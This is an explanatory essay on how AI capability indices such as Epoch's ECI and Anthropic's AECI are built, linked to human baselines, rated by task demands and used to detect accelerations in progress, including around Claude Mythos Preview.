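Specialized models can fit even less well. In Epoch's early data, the smallest version of Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model, scored 35% on GSM8K and 85 on the index, while Llama 2 13B scored 34% on GSM8K and 105 on the index. Anyone judging by the index alone would wrongly expect a large difference in school mathematics.

It is also unclear why one number works as well as it does. Epoch describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but companies work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

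In the deep world, a higher index score should mean better results even on tasks that no company has worked on, but in the contingent world it may not. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, and companies' heavy spending on specialized training data as stronger evidence. A good test would be a benchmark of something unusual that models haven't trained on, but outsiders don't know what is in the training data.

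Hong found a 17-point gap on Epoch's own work tasks, which suggests that even an ability measured by all the benchmarks isn't necessarily the one an employer wants.

Ho and colleagues checked whether companies' attention to particular benchmarks had distorted the scores. They estimated models' capabilities separately from nine recent benchmarks that leading companies report and ten that those companies don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two or three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large, so the result could be chance. But with only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Epoch has also seen some evidence that developers of open-weight models train for benchmarks more aggressively, in which case the index would understate how far behind those models are.

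### What a point means

Epoch acknowledges that absolute scores on the index have no meaning of their own, but describes the scale as linear. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. Lewis disputes this, arguing that the assumed curve, not the data, determines the size of each step.

A ten-point gain on the index multiplies a model's expected odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, wherever on the scale the gain occurs. The factor depends on the benchmark, and is e^(0.08 × 10), or 2.2, for WeirdML and e^(0.21 × 10), or 8.2, for ARC-AGI.

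That difference would disappear if all benchmarks had the same slope. Item response theory calls this special case the Rasch model, and Lewis accepts that researchers might find a set of AI benchmarks that satisfies it. They would then have a true interval scale, though only for the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. They still wouldn't know how those odds relate to ability in mathematics or science.

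The distances between models X, Y and Z depend on the choice of curve. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the real data just as well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the logistic curve. With a straight line and equal slopes, the distance between two models is proportional to the difference in their scores on a shared test.

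| Step | Logistic curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| From X to Z (88% to 95% on WinoGrande) | 0.95 units | 7 percentage points |
| From Z to Y (27% to 50% on test B) | 0.99 units | 23 percentage points |
| Size of the later step relative to the earlier one | 1.04 | 3.3 |

Both curves reproduce the four scores exactly and put the models in the same order. The steps from X to Z and from Z to Y are almost the same size with the logistic curve, but with the straight line the second is more than three times as large as the first. We can't determine from the scores which curve is right, so Lewis's basic point is correct.

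The example exaggerates the practical effect because it uses scores of 88% and 95%. The logistic curve is almost straight between about 30% and 70%, and models on the real index usually have several scores in that range. Lewis, who considers the choice of curve a fairly minor issue, found that the index has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a chart of the ranks alone would look much the same.

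However, that correlation doesn't show that the distances are right. Ranks are a poor measure of progress because they depend on how often companies release models. If a company split one large improvement into a hundred small releases, the last model would rank a hundred places higher instead of one. A close match between the index and the ranks mostly means that the models are spread fairly evenly along the scale.

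Lewis's more serious objection is to using one shape of curve for every benchmark. On any benchmark, the equation treats a rise from 88% to 95% as the same gain in capability as a rise from 27% to 49%. But a benchmark might have 90 easy questions and 10 extremely hard ones. Models would quickly reach 90% and then get stuck. A model that finally reached 95% might have needed a huge advance, but with a slope of 1, its estimated capability would rise by only 0.75 units. Other benchmarks might raise that estimate, but only if they tested the same range of ability and didn't have the same flaw.

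They may well share it, because people design new benchmarks to challenge the models available at the time. If several hard new benchmarks test programming, a model good at programming will rise on the index partly because the mix of tests has changed. Lewis compares this to linking school tests for different ages on one scale, where older children can seem to learn faster or slower than younger ones depending on the method. School testers often have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, whereas the index has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models by Lewis's count.

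Epoch's claim about equally impressive steps has had one informal test. When Ho and colleagues included older data, an early version of GPT-3 scored 1.01, GPT-4 scored 1.62 and GPT-5 scored 2.61. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was more than one and a half times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet many people found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel gradual, or that sparse data on older models made their scores unreliable. Lewis argues that the step sizes were never meaningful enough to compare with people's impressions.

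Both explanations could be partly right, and public impressions are imprecise. But if that rules them out as evidence against the scale, it also rules them out as evidence for it, and the word "impressive" then adds nothing to the statement about odds. Epoch would be safer saying that equal steps mean equal changes in the odds on a typical benchmark.

Time horizons don't settle the matter. The index has risen in roughly straight lines while METR's time horizons have grown exponentially, but Lewis thinks the two charts show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes. The formula that connects them supports this, since it converts equal steps on the index into equal multiples of the time horizon. Fithian notes that METR ties its scale to something people can interpret outside the test, while Epoch gives this up to combine many benchmarks.

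Ranking models, or saying that one is far ahead of another, doesn't require equal steps, but saying that progress has sped up does.

### Predicting scores from a few questions

Researchers can also judge a capability scale by its predictions, which avoids the dispute about units. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a few answers from a new model predict its scores on tasks it hasn't attempted.

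They collected answers from 65 models to 109,564 questions, covering 163 tasks. In each round, they used 55 models to learn the properties of the questions and treated the other 10 as new. Their best method used a new model's answers to only 16 questions to predict its average scores on 112 other tasks, with a typical error of less than 7 percentage points.

The method chooses each question based on the model's earlier answers. A question that the model will almost certainly get right provides little information. In item response theory, the information from a question is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. This is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, so the harder question provides about five times as much information. Krumdick and colleagues also took the amount of text into account, because some questions require 60 times as much as others. This reduced the text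 needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 tokens (word fragments) to 22,000.

Their method gives each model a general ability and three more specific ones. It predicted unseen tasks better than a version with a single ability, particularly when it could draw on many kinds of task. This fits Epoch's finding, from its components, that general capability accounts for a lot but not everything. Using results for each question also avoids the ECI's problem with split benchmarks, since dividing a test in two doesn't create new questions.

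The unseen tasks were new only to the ten models under test. The other 55 had already answered the questions, and the method estimated each question's difficulty from their answers. It therefore can't predict how models will do on a task that none has tried, so the results don't settle the question about the deep and contingent worlds. The main analysis also left out reasoning models, which now hold most of the top places on the ECI, although a preliminary check suggested that the method works for them too.

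### What the index costs

Fitting the 2025 version of the index took seconds on an ordinary computer. The Bayesian version needs more computing but no new tests. Epoch has made the code public, so anyone can refit the index with different benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the scale 100 times, the estimated rate of progress was usually between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, close to the original 0.55.

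Benchmark scores are expensive to produce. If each of the 1,324 scores in the paper had cost $500, the total would have been $662,000. Hard benchmarks can cost far more than $500 per run. For example, GPT-6 Astra's run on the Erdős problems cost $20,000. Epoch runs some benchmarks itself and takes the other scores from independent leaderboards and model developers.

Relying on other people's results has drawbacks. Companies may report only the scores that make their models look good. Epoch tries to counter this by running its own tests and using leaderboards that publish every result. Companies also stop reporting scores on saturated benchmarks, as they did with MMLU, which leaves fewer shared benchmarks to link old and new models. The index stays informative about the most capable models only as long as somebody keeps paying for harder benchmarks.

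The index also has no human test-takers. As Epoch AI points out, difficulty on this scale means difficulty for AI models. We can use a score of 174 to compare Claude Fable 5.2 with GPT-5, but we can't compare either model with a person without people's scores on the same benchmarks.

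## Placing people on an AI capability scale

The makers of many benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index have published human baselines. Researchers can add a group of people to the table of scores as if it were another model. The equation that estimates each model's capability then estimates the group's too, even relative to AIs that took none of the same tests.

In March 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, tried this in *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*. It sorted published human scores by expertise and got these estimates, on a scale where GPT-5 scored 2.81:

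| Group | Typical members | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Average Human | Crowd workers and volunteers | 0.55 |
| Skilled Generalist | Highly educated people outside their own field | 1.54 |
| Domain Expert | People with or pursuing a PhD in the field | 2.54 |
| Committee of Domain Experts | Several experts together | 2.97 |
| Top Performer | Exceptional individuals | 4.53 |

By this measure, the best models passed Domain Experts in 2025. The Lab projected that they would reach Top Performers in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. That interval looks far too narrow because the Top Performer group had only two scores, one from the best player of a game of guessing where photographs were taken and one from a mathematics student with three olympiad gold medals.

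### Why one axis failed

The table puts the groups in a sensible order only because the Lab dropped 8 of the 38 benchmarks. With all 38, Average Humans ranked above Skilled Generalists and Domain Experts. The Average Humans had mostly taken common-sense tests and visual puzzles, which are easy for people but have been hard for AI, while the experts had mostly taken difficult science tests. Since the index bases difficulty on how AIs perform, average people got a lot of credit for solving the puzzles.

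The conflict shows up in two pairs of scores. Skilled Generalists scored 98% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI and 22% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of specialist science. Suppose a model scores 10% on the puzzles and 60% on the science. If both tests have a slope of 1 and we ignore lucky guesses, the people's scores make the science test 5.2 units harder than the puzzles:

ln(0.98 ÷ 0.02) − ln(0.22 ÷ 0.78) = 5.2

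By the same calculation, the science test is 2.6 units easier for the model. An equation with one difficulty per test and one capability per test-taker can't reproduce both results.

The Lab also tried filling gaps in the table with estimated scores. This moved most expert groups back above Average Humans, but Average Humans still ranked too high. The Lab suspects this is because no Average Human scores exist for the hard benchmarks. More data would probably improve the order, but it wouldn't resolve a disagreement about which test is harder.

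### Four abilities instead of one

In a follow-up in September 2026, the Lab gave each test-taker four abilities. It also expanded the human groups to nine, adding more committees and two groups of high-school students. Each benchmark has a difficulty and four weights, which set how much each ability counts:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ − D)

Here the a's are abilities, the w's are weights, D is the difficulty, and g is the score from pure guessing. On a test with four options per question, g is 25%, so a test-taker whose weighted abilities add up to D should score 62.5%.

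Adding the abilities together lets a strong one make up for a weak one. This is doubtful for some tasks, since knowing more chemistry won't help someone who can't operate the design software a job requires. The Lab tried an alternative model in which a task needs all its abilities at once, but the fit did not converge.

Even the simpler version was hard to fit. Only 6% of the table's cells had scores, and the average test-taker had about six scores for estimating four abilities. There is also more than one way to divide the same results into four abilities, much as we can describe a place by how far north and east it is or how far northeast and northwest.

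The Lab therefore added two assumptions about order. The first applies to people and holds regardless of the data: Domain Experts are at least as good as Skilled Generalists at everything, and a committee is at least as good as its members. The second is a mild expectation, which can be overridden by the data, that each release in a model family improves on the last, and by more if the gap between them is longer.

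Without these assumptions, some repeated runs found one set of abilities and others found a different set. The rule for people didn't fix this by itself, but adding the expectation about model families did. In a version with three abilities, the runs still disagreed under both assumptions.

The Lab then compared how well each version predicted scores left out of the fit. On a logarithmic measure of the probability each version gave those scores, the final version beat the single-axis version by about 1,000 points and the four-axis version without the assumptions by 107. Most of the improvement therefore came from the extra axes. The evidence for exactly four axes is weaker. In the supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) point out that one earlier analysis of AI benchmark scores found three underlying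 factors and another found only one. The number depends on which tests and models researchers include.

### Where the best models stand

The Lab named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models, September 2026 | Projected crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Above Average Humans, near Skilled Generalists | Domain Experts by spring 2027, Top Performers by mid-2028 |
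| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above all nine groups | Already passed |
| Agentic Capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | Near Skilled Generalists | Committee of Domain Experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people | None |

The last row provides little information about current AI, because the benchmarks that best define Legacy QA are old question-answering tests that nobody had run on a model released after mid-2024.

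The dates assume that progress continues at its recent rate, which the Lab measured over a year and a half. They are also very uncertain, with 95% intervals that extend for several more years but all end by 2035.

These results come from six of the Lab's ten runs. The other four found the same axes but placed the human groups differently. They put people much lower on the agentic axis, by an average of 2.71 units, so the best models would soon pass every group. They also put people higher on the puzzle axis, which left the best models still below Average Humans. Both sets of runs fitted the scores equally well. The six-to-four split does not mean that the first answer has a 60% chance of being right, because a run's result can depend on its starting point.

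The disagreement is probably due to a lack of human scores. The Lab had none for the Remote Labor Index or SWE-Bench Pro. Its most relevant human score was from OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, where students unfamiliar with the software completed 72.4% of the tasks. On the puzzle axis, the Lab had no Domain Expert scores for ARC-AGI or ARC-AGI-2. The projection that AI will match experts at puzzles by spring 2027 therefore depends heavily on the assumption that experts are at least as good at puzzles as generalists.

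On the science axis, where experts and models have taken many of the same tests, the two sets of runs differed by an average of only 0.04 units.

### Passing the experts in science

The Lab gives the best models an 85% to 95% chance of being above each human group in science. WMDP, in the last two rows, tests knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

| Test | Domain Experts | Best model |
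|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 81% | 95% |
| WMDP Biology | 61% | 88% |
| WMDP Chemistry | 43% | 81% |

Experts' scores depend on which experts take the test. Another group of PhD-level experts, recruited by OpenAI, scored 70% on GPQA Diamond, but the best model leads both groups by a wide margin.

The Skilled Generalists' 22% on that test is slightly below the 25% they could expect from guessing. They had or were pursuing PhDs in other fields, and they had an incentive to do well. They did so badly partly because GPQA's Diamond set includes only questions that most non-experts had got wrong. On the larger GPQA set, people from other fields scored 43% in biology and 31% in chemistry.

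The gap between 22% and 81% shows how much the test depends on knowing the particular field. Language models are trained on text about every field on the test, while a chemist knows mainly chemistry. The Lab therefore interprets the models' lead as evidence more of broad recall than of an ability to do science.

The axis also places every model since 2023 above all the human groups, although the Lab's earlier version showed AI reaching Domain Experts only in 2025. If "above the experts" meant better at science, the 2023 models would already have been better scientists than people with PhDs, which is hard to believe.

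### Rating the tasks instead of the test-takers

The tasks themselves can also give a scale meaning in human terms. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rubrics for rating what a question demands. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person to answer. Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with three example questions per level.

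GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 questions and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86, on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. People who had no part in the project might agree with GPT-4o less.

The researchers chose the levels to reflect how many people could answer the questions at each level. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10^(level − 1) should succeed, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5.

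A model's ability is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Zhou and colleagues measure each ability using only questions on which no other demand is higher, so that other demands don't interfere. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences, which by the rule of thumb means it had an even chance on questions that about one person in 2,000 could answer. Adding other models to the study wouldn't change this estimate, whereas a score on the Epoch index can shift when new models are added.

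The ratings also help explain why one model can do well on some "reasoning" tests and badly on others. In the version Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, a small DeepSeek model had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 in three kinds of reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, where typical questions require no more than level 2 in any of the three, and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, an olympiad mathematics test with demands around 4 and 5. It did slightly worse on GPQA than on the easy version of OlymMATH, even though GPQA requires less reasoning, because it requires more scientific knowledge. This supports the Lab's doubts about its own science axis.

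### Predicting success on new questions

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the ratings could predict which questions a model would get right. For each of 15 models, they trained a simple statistical program on the 18 ratings and a measure of how easy each question was to guess. They compared this program with a language model trained on the full text of the questions and with a program that used numerical summaries of the words.

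The table shows AUROC scores. An AUROC is the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
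| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings had the clearest advantage on new benchmarks, where evaluators most need predictions. Their predicted probabilities there were typically within about 4 percentage points of the actual success rates, while the language model's were off by 12. Once GPT-4o had produced the ratings, training took 4 seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the language model.

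Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, says the method predicts performance on new tasks and reports "approximately 88% accuracy" for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure appears to be an AUROC rather than the share of predictions that were correct. The two models' AUROCs were 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks, but 0.85 and 0.84 on new ones.

Predictions were weaker for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues blame this partly on a shortage of very hard questions. The problem must be worse for the models of late 2026, which are far stronger than o1. Telling those models apart would require harder questions and levels above 5.

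### How rare is a level-5 answer?

Zhou and colleagues equated level 5 with one person in 10,000, based on their judgment and some education statistics. Good predictions don't show that this figure is right. Romero and colleagues checked it against their estimates for the world's population. If the rule of thumb were right, each extra level would make success ten times rarer.

| Demand | Success becomes rarer per level by a factor of | Over three levels |
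|---|---|---|
| Volume of work | 32 | 33,000 |
| Attention | 17 | 4,900 |
| Rule of thumb | 10 | 1,000 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 300 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 130 |
| Comprehension and expression | About 1 | About 1 |

A model at level 4 in both knowledge and attention is therefore not equally exceptional in both by human standards. In comprehension, the levels barely predict how many people would succeed.

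These factors are rough. There were few questions at the higher levels, and for understanding other people's minds, the estimated success rate even rose with the level. The population figures also come from language models, whose adjustments did not always help. When Romero and colleagues asked the models to predict a full sample's results from a subgroup's, the predictions were off by only 3 or 4 points on one set of reasoning tests. On the TIMSS school tests, they were off by 12 to 16 points and correlated with the true results at 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted scores correlated at about 0.83, so using them directly would have ranked the questions better.

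### When a link to people is sound

Researchers can predict an AI's results without shared tests by rating tasks, but comparing the AI with people still requires data from people, preferably on the same tests. Some of the missing data would be cheap to collect. If 12 experts took a set of visual puzzles for $200 each, the amount *ABC-Bench* paid biologists per task, the total would be $2,400. If their scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, their average would have a standard error of about 5 points. That average would replace an assumption in the Lab's fit with a measurement. Human scores for long agentic tasks would cost much more.

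Scores for people and AIs also have to measure the same thing. On ARC-AGI, the human panel's 98% is the share of puzzles on which at least two participants had some success. If ten people each have a 60% chance of solving a puzzle, at least two of them will solve it 99.8% of the time. The panel's figure therefore isn't comparable with a model's score from one or two attempts. For PRBench, a set of legal and financial tasks, the Lab entered 79.6% as the human score, but that figure is the rate at which experts agreed with each other.

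Group labels can be just as loosely defined. The olympiad medalist counted as a Top Performer in March and a Domain Expert in September. An MMLU score of 89.8%, which the benchmark's makers had estimated from strong students' exam results, moved from Domain Experts to top high-school students. Such relabeling can make the claim "AI has passed Domain Experts" true or false even when AI hasn't changed.

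Within each axis, tests should also have roughly the same order of difficulty for people and AIs. Researchers can check this by removing a known human score, refitting the scale and seeing how well the scale predicts it. The Lab did this kind of check on all its scores together, but most of them came from AIs. A separate result for the human scores would be much better evidence that the link works.

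Even a scale that passed this check could mislead if its tests mostly measured recall. People usually learn a field through years of practice in it, so a high score on a science exam is some evidence that a person can do research. It is weaker evidence for an AI that learned the facts without the practice. Tests that supply the necessary facts and require an experiment or an analysis would be a better way to link people and AIs on the scale, though they would take longer and be harder to grade.

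One reader of the Lab's first version objected that AI couldn't have surpassed average people, generalists and experts, because people in all three groups still had jobs. The Lab replied that its results covered only short, well-defined technical questions. The same limit applies to the four-axis version, though its agentic axis includes some longer tasks.

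## Reading a speed-up from a trend line: 2024 and Claude Mythos Preview

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's projected dates assume that AI keeps improving at its recent rate. To check whether that rate has changed, researchers plot the highest score so far on a capability index against time and look for a bend. Epoch AI found one in its public index in 2024. Anthropic found another in its own version of the index, the AECI, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

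### Fitting two lines

The usual method fits two straight lines that meet at a date called the breakpoint:

score = starting level + first slope × years since the start + change in slope × years since the breakpoint

The last term is zero until the breakpoint. For each possible breakpoint, a program finds the starting level and two slopes that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the lines and the actual scores. It then keeps the breakpoint with the smallest sum.

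Epoch AI applied this method to 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. Only the 17 that had set a new record on the index counted toward the trend. April 8, 2024 fitted best out of 5,000 candidate dates. The record rose by 8.3 points per year until then and by 15.5 points per year afterward, which Epoch describes as a 90% acceleration.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so a better fit alone is not evidence of a speed-up. Epoch therefore compared the two models using AIC and BIC, standard measures that add a penalty for each number estimated from the data, with lower scores being better. The two-line model scored 43.6 on AIC and 47.0 on BIC, against 48.8 and 50.4 for the single line. When Epoch repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the 17 points, the two-line model had the lower score about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC.

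This comparison is somewhat biased toward the two lines. Epoch counted the breakpoint as one extra number, but a search through 5,000 dates has more chances to find a good fit by luck than an ordinary estimate. With 17 points, BIC adds a penalty of about 2.8 (ln 17) for each extra number. If the search were penalized as three extra numbers instead of one, the single line would have the better score.

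| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points per year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points per year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | April 8, 2024 | March 17, 2023 to August 19, 2024 |

The date is very uncertain. Epoch notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but the first of these, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out on September 12, 2024, after the interval ends. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which aren't reasoning models, had already raised the record by five points between early April and late May. Before that, the record had risen by only 1.5 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024.

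There may not have been a sudden break. Epoch didn't compare its two lines with a smooth curve that gets steadily steeper. If progress had followed such a curve, the method would still have returned a breakpoint, probably near the middle of the period. The middle of Epoch's period is about the end of November 2023, well inside the interval.

### How soon, and how reliably

To test how quickly this kind of method would detect a real acceleration, Ho and colleagues ran it on synthetic data. In a typical setup, 600 simulated models came out over ten years, and each took a random quarter of 30 simulated benchmarks. At some point the models began to improve two, four or eight times as fast. The program used only the benchmark scores, and it flagged an acceleration if the slope after its best breakpoint was large enough compared with the slope before.

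With moderate noise in the data, the program detected a twofold acceleration within two or three months if all the models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which roughly quadrupled when noise rose from half the normal level to four times that level. The program was also 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, it didn't detect an eightfold acceleration much sooner than a twofold one.

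The program also raised false alarms. When progress had not accelerated, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average (14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the period). Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that progress has doubled in speed, and that the program never misses a real doubling. In 100 such situations, it would raise 20 true alarms and about 30 false ones (38% of the other 80). An alarm would therefore raise our estimate from 20% to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

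On real data from 2023 onward, Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 of their units a year, equivalent to about 8 and 16 points a year on the published index. The ratio was 1.95, just below their alarm threshold of 2. When they added the sparser data from earlier years, the ratio fell to about 1.7.

The simulations covered only one source of false alarms. Their benchmarks became harder at a steady rate but always tested the same thing, whereas real benchmarks started testing something different. The dispute over 2024 centers on that change.

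### Lewis's rival explanation

Time horizons seem to confirm the bend in the index. Epoch found that they began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. Ho and colleagues cite a larger speed-up of 75% from METR's own work, in which the doubling time fell from seven months to four. Two independent measures that bend at about the same time would be much better evidence than one.

Lewis doubts that they are independent. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, but so did many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which those models are particularly good at. Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onward have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones, so scores on them rise more sharply with ability.

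Sharper benchmarks don't necessarily bend the index, because its equation gives each benchmark its own discrimination. But the index may not fully allow for the change, because its fitting method includes a mild penalty that pulls the discriminations toward zero. Lewis found that without this penalty, the newer benchmarks were about twice as discriminating as the older ones. If the true ratio is 2 but the fit uses 1.5, gains on the newer benchmarks would look about a third too large (2 ÷ 1.5). That could explain part of the bend, but not a near-doubling.

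The change in subject matter could account for more. Suppose models' knowledge improves by 8 points every year, while their reasoning improves by 8 points a year before 2024 and 16 points a year afterwards. An index that always gave the two equal weight would speed up from 8 points a year to 12. An index whose new benchmarks nearly all tested reasoning would speed up from 8 to almost 16. Reasoning does accelerate in this example, but the second index exaggerates how much AI as a whole has accelerated.

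Lewis sees a similar problem in METR's tasks. The shortest ones come from a set of single software actions, and most of the rest come from HCAST, a set of longer jobs. A job with many steps magnifies small differences in reliability. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 36% of 20-step jobs (0.95²⁰), while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 82%.

METR fits one curve per AI across both sets, so it can't allow discrimination to differ between them. Lewis finds that progress on METR's tasks speeds up at about the time models have mastered the single actions and are moving on to the longer jobs. METR's original paper also found a steeper trend on HCAST alone. Lewis thinks both measures may show a speed-up because researchers "start giving reasoning tests to the reasoning models".

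### Which explanation fits better

A fixed benchmark offers a useful check because its mix of tasks stays the same. Lewis reports that Epoch looked for the 2024 acceleration in WeirdML, the set of unusual machine learning tasks, and didn't find it. This is what Lewis's explanation predicts. But a single benchmark is noisier than an index of dozens, so WeirdML could miss a real acceleration. Progress could also have sped up in most subjects but not in this one.

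Epoch found a bend in a group of four mathematics benchmarks. This is weaker support for a general acceleration than it seems, because three of the four came out after the start of 2024, and the older one's discrimination is 30% to 40% lower than theirs. The group therefore changed much as the whole index did. Lewis thinks the bend is smaller in mathematics than in the index, which would fit a smaller change in discrimination, but concedes this may be wishful thinking.

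Lewis calls the case "far from conclusive" for other reasons too. The newer benchmarks may be more discriminating, and the index may have allowed for that correctly. The older ones may look less discriminating only because most of the models in the data are too good for them. The comparison also depends on an arbitrary cut at 2024 and on benchmark release dates, some of which Lewis had to look up.

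On the forum LessWrong, one reader of Lewis's essay replied that the index and time horizons correlate strongly, much as different intelligence tests do. Lewis accepted this as partial evidence for a general ability, but not as evidence for the size of the steps on either scale. The correlation can't settle the dispute about 2024, because two measures with the same distortion would also correlate.

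The faster pace has lasted. GPT-5 scored 150 on the index in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, a rise of about 19 points a year. But a lasting change in the benchmarks would also produce a lasting change in the slope. There is good evidence that results on mathematics, coding and reasoning benchmarks have improved faster since 2024. The evidence is weaker for AI in general, and the agreement between the index and time horizons adds less support than it first appears to.

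Researchers could test the two explanations more directly by running models from before and after the break on one fixed set of benchmarks that has a similar mix of subjects at every level of difficulty. Most of the work would be finding suitable benchmarks, since older models cost little to run where companies still offer them.

### One model, two very different slopes

The bend in Anthropic's data mattered because the company's safety threshold was a doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. Anthropic introduced the AECI in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report that accompanied the model, as a way to watch for such a change.

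The AECI uses Epoch's method with far more benchmarks. It draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. AECI scores aren't comparable with the public index because few benchmarks and models link the public and internal data. Anthropic plots only its own models, uses the best setting for each, and leaves out any model that didn't beat all its predecessors.

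Epoch searched for the best breakpoint, but Anthropic placed the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The ratio of the slopes ranged from 1.86 to 4.3:

| Position of the break | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The slope before the break is almost the same in both rows. The slope after it differs so much because it is based on very few models. When the break is at Opus 4.6, the only later model is Mythos Preview, which came two months afterwards, so the second line just connects the break to that one score.

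Suppose, for example, that a company's models have been gaining 15 points a year. The company releases model A, then model B two and a half months later, then model C two months after that. Model B scores 3 points above A, which is on trend, and model C scores 8 points above B.

| | Break at model A | Break at model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the break to model C | 11 points in 4.5 months | 8 points in 2 months |
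| Points per year after the break | 29 | 48 |
| Ratio to the earlier slope | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Ratio if C's true score is 2 points lower | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Ratio if C comes out a month later | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The same models can support a speed-up ratio of 2 or of more than 3. The shorter the period after the break in the trend, the more the ratio depends on errors in the last score and on the release date, which is partly a business decision. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months, or in three if the company had taken another month to release it fully.

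The score was also uncertain because Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which left few to estimate its score. Anthropic tried removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also repeated the analysis at past release dates to see whether every new model had looked like a break from the trend when it came out. It concluded that the trend had bent upward, but that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method. It worried most about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker.

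Ho and colleagues' simulations produced frequent false alarms even with about 60 models a year. Anthropic's trend line has only nine models in total, which is further reason for caution.

### Claude Opus 4.7 and the public index

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. In the Opus 4.7 system card, it compared both models with the earlier trend. A single line through its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above that line, within the normal range of error, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend.

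The distance from the old trend is a steadier measure than the ratio of slopes. A 2-point error in Mythos Preview's score would change the distance by 2 points, but it could change the ratio from 3.2 to 2.4, as in the example. Measuring the distance also doesn't require choosing a breakpoint among the latest models.

Opus 4.7 is evidence against a jump across all the models Anthropic was building at the time. If better research methods had raised them all equally, Opus 4.7 should also have been well above the trend line. But it came too soon to show whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research on later models. It also didn't affect the ratio of slopes, because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and Anthropic leaves such models out.

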